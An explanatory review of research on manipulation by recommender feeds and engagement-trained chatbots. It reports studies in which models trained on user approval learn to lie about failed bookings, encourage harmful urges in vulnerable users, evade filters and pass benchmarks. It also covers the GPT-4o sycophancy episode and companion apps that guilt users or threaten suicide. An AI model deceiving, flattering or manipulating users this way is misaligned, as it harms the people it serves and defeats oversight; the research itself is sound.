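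In their simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 articles from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, the rule used earlier to model a human player.

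With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. It spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and treated new users the same way. For centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift, it recommended what they already liked.

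A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the source with the best record, earned a similar reward. Tampering therefore gained very little here, yet training repeatedly produced it. Kasirzadeh and Evans rightly find this worrying, because it means that a small incentive can be enough to produce tampering. It also suggests that a company could sometimes avoid tampering without losing much, if it knew to look for an alternative.

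The simulation cannot establish that feeds polarise people, because the recommender exploited the simulation's built-in rule about opposing articles. That rule simplifies findings from studies of social media.

### Measuring a shift and penalising it

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving that user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies estimate these shifts before releasing a recommender. A company would train a model on its logs to infer what users currently want and predict what they will choose next. It would then let the new recommender interact with this model and track how the simulated preferences change.

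The company also needs a standard for deciding which shifts in users' preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest two "safe" reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed. The recommender is safer if the items people choose would have appealed to them under these preferences too. The researchers added both measures to the training reward, which fell if the recommender moved people towards things they would not otherwise have wanted.

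One test of the idea used simulated users who were easier to predict when they held certain preferences. A system that planned ahead therefore had a reason to shift users toward those preferences.

| Simulated recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
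| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would earlier have found worthless. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both reference points, but engagement was 5.28, about 30% below the 7.49 reached by planning ahead without it. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. Compared with the short-sighted recommender, the loss is only about 8%, which makes the penalty easier to defend at a company whose recommender does not yet plan ahead.

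Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers estimated the changes from logs instead, they still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they could badly underestimate the problem. They estimated one unpenalised recommender's total across the three measures at 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. An audit that relies on such estimates might correctly identify the worse of two systems and still make it look acceptable.

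The reference points are debatable too. A feed that introduces someone to gardening has shifted their preferences, so the penalty would apply even if they were delighted. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a consequence of being cautious. They also acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and that nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences.

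### Can users train a feed back?

A common piece of advice is to click only on what you want to see more of. *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* objects that this gives people the false impression that they were in control all along. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out mathematically when the advice can succeed.

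In Shirali's model, a person deliberately decides whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to ten songs in a row when she starts on the singer, and four when she starts on calm music. A music service that maximises listening time will offer her the singer. She has to turn the singer down more than 60% of the time to make calm music the better choice for the service, because accepting 40% of the time would average four songs per offer, the same as calm music.

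Each time a user refuses a tempting item, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they value, while everyone else is steered towards what keeps them engaged. The horizon can be long, especially if many other users really prefer the tempting item, because it is then reasonable to predict that she does too.

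A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit, can shorten the horizon considerably. It lets her express disapproval while giving up less of what she enjoys. X's "not interested" button is one example. With the December weights, a 2% predicted chance that she will press it takes 1.11 off a post's score, which is more than a like predicted with certainty adds. The weights don't show how many presses it would take to raise the prediction to 2%.

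Shirali's result is a theorem about idealised users rather than a measurement of real ones. It assumes that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves and that people's interests stay fixed during a session. If a feed changes what the listener wants while she is trying to train it, she may stop trying before she reaches the critical horizon.

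## Do social media feeds change their users?

Simulated users change because a researcher wrote a rule that makes them change. To find out whether feeds change real people, researchers have compared feeds, reordered them and paid people to switch between them. Their results bear on three claims that people often treat as one in public debate.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
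| Feeds amplify certain content | A comparison with a baseline, such as the newest posts from accounts the same person follows | A count of angry posts in the ranked feed alone |
| Feeds change attitudes or habits | An experiment that assigns people to different feeds at random and measures them afterwards | A finding that heavy users hold more extreme views |
| Feeds lead users step by step to more extreme material | Records of the same people over time, and a way to separate the effect of recommendations from that of the users' own searches | A chain of recommendations that someone could have followed |

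A feed can amplify angry posts without changing the people who see them. It can also shift people's opinions without making their views extreme.

### What feeds amplify

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed, and the other was the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow.

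Participants rated all the tweets in a mixed order. Those from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other camp, by 0.17. Participants were reacting to single tweets, so the results don't show a lasting change in anyone's views.

The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. At least for politics, then, a feed can hold people's attention longer while showing them tweets they say they want less.

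Ranking by what people say they want has a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other camp disappeared. Hostility towards the other camp stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find more civil posts from opponents.

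Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. They asked 715 Americans how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Participants tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

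Replies may help explain this. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to things they object to, and those replies may lead the feed to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say this loop is possible but still needs a causal test. Their evidence from individual behaviour is thin, since it covers 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up only about 7% of engagement.

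### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff ran experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological one for up to three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters.

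*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months, the researchers reduced how often Facebook showed users posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These posts made up 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The sample of 23,377 people was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. A related experiment removed reshared posts and also found no effect on attitudes.

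### Switching it on

The Meta experiments tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people switch to one. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

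People who switched from X's chronological feed to its ranked one used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect on political views. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

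A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two results less than 1% of the time. This calculation is needed because two results do not necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other is not.

The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off does not undo these follows. This is the clearest field evidence of stepwise influence, because recommendations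 led people to follow accounts, which then supplied more posts.

The explanation is still uncertain. Fewer than half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from everyone else in how they responded to new content. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

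### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked only hostile political posts in users' feeds on X. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, so the researchers did not need X's permission. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

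The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of changed feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group. On a scale from 0 to 100, this group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts, and the treated group ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction.

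The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not the emotions they reported afterwards. The researchers ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

In a much longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking demoted toxic posts and promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

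Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or empathy for the other side, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the rankings might have had a larger effect if they had also changed feeds on phones.

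### How can null and positive results both be sound?

Some of the disagreement disappears when the effects are expressed on the same scale. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect Stray reported is less than a quarter of that. Both results can be correct if feeds have small effects on polarisation.

The experiments also changed different things. The Meta study's chronological feed removed the ranking without targeting hostile posts. It reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi's extension removed about nine tenths of the hostile posts that participants would otherwise have seen. The feeds also differed in how much political content there was to change. Political posts made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, compared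 with 32% for Piccardi's participants, whom the researchers had selected partly because their feeds contained politics.

Some attitudes probably change more easily than others. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that opinions about current issues can change within weeks, while party identity may take much longer. This would explain why people's views on the Trump investigations changed but their party identification did not.

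If a ranked feed has already shaped whom someone follows, switching it off for a few weeks can't show how it affected them over several years. Leaving the platform altogether is a bigger change, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on the whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed consistently makes a debate less segregated, even though experiments find little change in individuals' polarisation. A platform-wide change might also alter what people write. None of these experiments could measure that, because when a few thousand people get a different feed, everyone else keeps posting for the old one.

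### Do recommendations lead down a rabbit hole?

In the usual story about YouTube, someone starts with mainstream political videos, and the site's recommendations lead them to a more partisan channel and then to an extremist one. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites an audit by Ribeiro and colleagues that traced such pathways through recommended channels. It also cites work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who used records of what a panel of people watched.

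Recommendations can create a path to extremist videos that hardly anyone takes. Suppose each page shows twenty recommendations, one of which leads to something more extreme, and extremist videos are four steps away. Software that always clicks the most extreme option gets there in four clicks. Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 160,000 chance of doing so. Real people fall somewhere in between, depending on what they want to watch.

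Later studies of YouTube found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli and colleagues note. This suggests that many viewers already want this material, and is evidence against the idea that recommendations routinely radicalise people who had no interest in it. But recommendations could still play a part, because a recommendation may have led to the subscription, as happened with follows on X. To settle this, researchers would need to know how each viewer first found the channel and what similar viewers watched without the recommendation.

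Short-video apps make it even harder to separate what users choose from what the app shows them. The next clip starts without a search or a click on a title. According to a 2021 report cited by Milli and colleagues, TikTok predicted how long users would watch each clip. If a viewer lingers on a disturbing clip and the app shows her more like it, researchers can't tell from her viewing history alone whether her tastes changed or the app misread her.

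### What test accounts can and cannot show

Researchers often study these systems with sock puppets, which are accounts run by software that imitates ordinary users. Some only follow chosen accounts and read what appears. Others start with a viewing history of political videos, or carry out a fixed script of actions. Morosini and colleagues cite examples on YouTube and TikTok.

Researchers can script two sock puppet accounts to behave identically except in one respect, so a difference between their feeds beyond random variation shows how the platform responds to that difference in behavior. If one account watches every dieting clip to the end and the other skips them, researchers can measure how quickly the feeds diverge. But because a script decides what each account watches, the experiment can't show how many people would have kept watching and how many would have lost interest.

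In November 2024, Morosini and colleagues ran language-model accounts on X that could judge each post before deciding whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The ranked feed contained 39% more toxic posts than the chronological one and 32% more posts that set groups against each other. The absolute differences were modest. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one, while divisive posts made up 14% and about 18.5%.

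Left-leaning accounts saw 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no clear increase. Both received more right-leaning content, and right-leaning accounts also received 17% less left-leaning content. The accounts never wrote replies, so the loop that Epstein and colleagues propose can't directly explain the extra toxic posts, although opening other users' replies may have had a similar effect.

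Changing only the age, gender or location available to X made little difference on average across the characters. In comparisons for individual characters, 26 of 252 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the effects went in different directions. An audit that reports only averages could miss these differences.

Language models make test accounts more varied, but an account playing a moderate stays moderate however many extreme posts it reads, so it can't imitate a person being drawn down a rabbit hole. The researchers also instructed the model to act on at least one post in five, and every account was new. The method provides good evidence about what X shows to a given kind of user, but it can't show whether the user changes.

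### Are companies and states already steering thought?

A pseudonymous author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, makes a much stronger claim. In *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, written by December 2023, "trevor" argues that companies and intelligence agencies are probably already using behavioural data to steer what people think without their knowledge.

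The argument has some force, because software can already find effective posts by trial and error. trevor adds that, with enough data, software could learn which of a person's beliefs depend on which others, and then work out which ones to target. Governments at war have an obvious reason to want such a tool.

Field experiments provide some evidence that social media feeds change their users. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's feelings about the other political party, and 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The extension did not use a profile of each person. Unlike the researchers, a platform controls the feed on people's phones, has years to experiment, and can choose from every post on its servers. None of the experiments searched for the ranking that would change opinions most, so a determined company might produce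 larger effects.

But the essay's most striking examples are hypothetical, as trevor says. In one, American agencies discover that posts against Putin are the best way to discourage Ukrainian men from dodging the draft. In another, agencies adjust the feeds of antiwar bloggers until their facial expressions resemble those of people with severe depression. The essay cites no document, leak or measurement showing that either happened.

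Trevor is also 95% confident that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies used methods of roughly this power to steer opinion on the war in Ukraine or Covid. He says his model would be false if, for example, governments turned out to have relied only on ordinary censorship. But his confidence is not evidence that this happened, and his case rests mostly on motive and technical opportunity. Investigators have documented covert campaigns that use fake accounts, but such campaigns don't require the ability to map and control individual minds.

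The X experiment is the closest match in the field evidence. People who switched to the ranked feed in 2023 became more favourable to the Kremlin's position on Ukraine, by 0.12 standard deviations, so an American company's algorithm did shift opinion on one of the two subjects trevor named. The experiment provides no evidence that anyone at X intended this, and a system that promotes engaging posts could have caused the shift by accident.

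The shift was also small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had switched to the ranked feed would hold the more pro-Kremlin view only about 53% of the time. A shift of that size could matter in a close election, but it is far from controlling what a particular person thinks.

Opinions are also harder to optimise for than clicks, because a platform sees clicks immediately but has to infer changes of opinion or ask users about them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, it would need to survey about 1,100 people for each version of a feed. For a shift as small as Stray's, it would need more than 21,000 per version. A large platform could do this, or use a proxy such as whom people follow, so covertly nudging average opinion looks feasible. Steering individuals precisely would require much more information about how each person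 responds. Secrecy could explain why no evidence of such a programme has come out, but that possibility doesn't justify 95% confidence that one exists.

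## Do chatbots built for engagement learn to manipulate?

A chatbot composes each reply for the person reading it, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. If developers train a chatbot on users' approval, it can learn to use any wording that earns approval, including wording that misleads. Researchers have repeatedly produced this result in simulations. The evidence is weaker for chatbots that people use, partly because a manipulative reply can also come from written instructions or the app's design.

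### How approval can reward a false answer

Suppose a chatbot books flights, and the booking system fails. If the chatbot admits this, 20% of users give it a thumbs-up. If it says the booking went through, 80% do, because they can't yet tell that this is false. At first, the chatbot gives the false answer only 1% of the time. After each round of conversations, the developers train it to imitate the answers that users liked.

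A false answer is four times as likely to be liked, so each round of training multiplies the odds of a false answer by four. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the share of false answers rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39% and then 72% after four rounds. Users liked the good news in these answers and never approved of deception, but the training reinforced both.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training in four settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

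In the therapy setting, users rated the chatbot highly when it supported a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage these urges. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In the booking setting, it learned to say that failed bookings had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip so the user would give up on it.

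These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The researchers got similar results with other models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters.

But Williams and colleagues also decided how the simulated users would respond. In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the team concedes is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, so the model could not lead anyone through a series of small steps. The team tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than the short version.

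Williams and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

### Targeting the vulnerable few

Most people would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment, but this time only a minority of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information about this minority implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

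Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. In effect, it learned to use profiles to select whom to manipulate, although nobody had programmed it to look for vulnerable people.

An invented example shows why training would favour treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users but only 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 69.0% approval, and one that always encourages people gets 11.6%. A chatbot that encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice gets 70.4%, the highest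 of the three.

On a company's dashboard, the change from 69.0% to 70.4% would look like a modest improvement. Reading a few conversations might not reveal the cause, because a random sample of 20 would have a 67% chance of including none with a vulnerable user.

Training on paid reviewers' ratings carries less of this risk. The model usually has no information about the reviewer who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on reviewers in general. When users give the ratings, their conversations may reveal a great deal about them.

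### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour. The first was to mix examples of safe answers into the training data. In the therapy setting, this reduced the behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

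They also had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the filter caught false confirmations, so the model stopped giving them and learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user would eventually discover that a ticket did not exist, but might never realise that the chatbot had raised doubts about the weather in New York because its booking tool had failed.

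Standard tests often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. These tests measured toxic language and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the model scored no worse after training than before. This makes sense because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the manipulation.

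Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. A monitor that looked only for openly malicious plans would have missed most of these cases.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

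A company may care more about sales than about ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, twenty simulated people read two versions and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the models on the winners. In one variant of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

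The abstract reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, so the model with 7.5% more engagement won 57.5% of the time. The increases in deception are relative to rates that were mostly low. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs one trained model's gain with another's increase in deception.

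The following comparison uses the version of the training in which models predicted the audience's thoughts, and each row describes a single trained model.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
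| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception usually rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One sales pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78.

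Deception and success are less closely linked than the name "Moloch's Bargain" suggests. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. Llama's sales pitches won about six more times per hundred, but only about 0.3 more per hundred were deceptive, so falsehoods can't explain most of the improvement. The training probably made the pitches livelier in many ways, a few of which involved inventing details.

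El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result and suggests that simulated customers can be good enough to train a more persuasive seller. It does not show that people preferred the deceptive pitches.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

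OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect even if the main signal still scores honest answers higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when ratings make up more than a third of the total.

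OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. The company therefore used people's immediate approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

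The company completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

This is the best-documented case of training on approval going wrong in a deployed chatbot. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake, but OpenAI called that explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test of the rating signal alone.

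Users often notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. Some users had tested for flattery by asking several chatbots the same question, proposing deliberately bad business ideas, or pretending to be someone else to see whether the answer changed. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or dealing with trauma. A sincere rating from someone in distress may therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer helped.

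### Does preference data cause sycophancy?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which a model is shown pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that people or other models preferred. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions.

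Developers train a model first on ordinary text, then on example answers that it learns to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and then through preference training. At each stage, Yang and colleagues measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it gave undue support or avoided being direct when users asked for personal advice.

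Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On personal advice, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed them by no more than four points.

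The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. All the datasets that activated the pattern most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning.

This seriously challenges the usual explanation, but it doesn't completely rule out preference data as a cause. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones, so the incentive to be sycophantic existed even where its effect was small. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy could have entered the data that way. The models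 they studied had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

The result is compatible with OpenAI's account because the two concern different kinds of training. Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of paired answers, while OpenAI added live user ratings to the training of a model that was already partly sycophantic. Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained their model on its users' reactions. It seems likely that models learn much of their sycophancy by imitation, and that rewarding approval can then make it worse. Removing the rating signal would prevent that increase but would leave the sycophancy learned by imitation.

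### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so their owners have a reason to keep conversations going. Users often end these conversations by saying goodbye, as they would to a person, so the app can detect when they are about to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people checked the replies for tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and language suggesting the user could not leave.

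Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one such tactic. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used one. A model wrote the users' side of these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Real users may also say goodbye after much longer conversations than these. In the conversation records the researchers examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, but the share passed half among the longest ones.

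To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six prepared replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
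| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea not to be left | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every tactic kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's claim that such replies increase engagement by up to 14 times appears to come from comparing the first two rows. The largest average gain in time was 82 seconds.

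The hint made people curious, and the more aggressive replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, so they weren't staying because they enjoyed the conversation. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it. Someone who stays to reassure a chatbot they are trying to leave is not responding to a reason for staying, which fits the definition of manipulation fairly well.

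However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the hint, because almost anyone would ask about an unfinished remark, while a plain goodbye gives people nothing to answer. A harmless open-ended reply would have made a fairer comparison. The participants were also strangers to Jessie, so the experiment can't show how a plea would affect someone who had talked to the same companion every night for a year.

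These tactics can also harm the company. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive language did the most damage. As with mild dark patterns, subtler tactics may serve a company better. Hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people chatting longest and provoked few complaints.

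### Companions that resist being left

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some used dedicated companion apps, and others used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Many of the companions ended each message with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. Some asked users for care. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. A woman said hers repeatedly asked whether she really loved it. Another woman planned to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

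While a woman was visiting her boyfriend, one AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. Another user had created that companion, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book.

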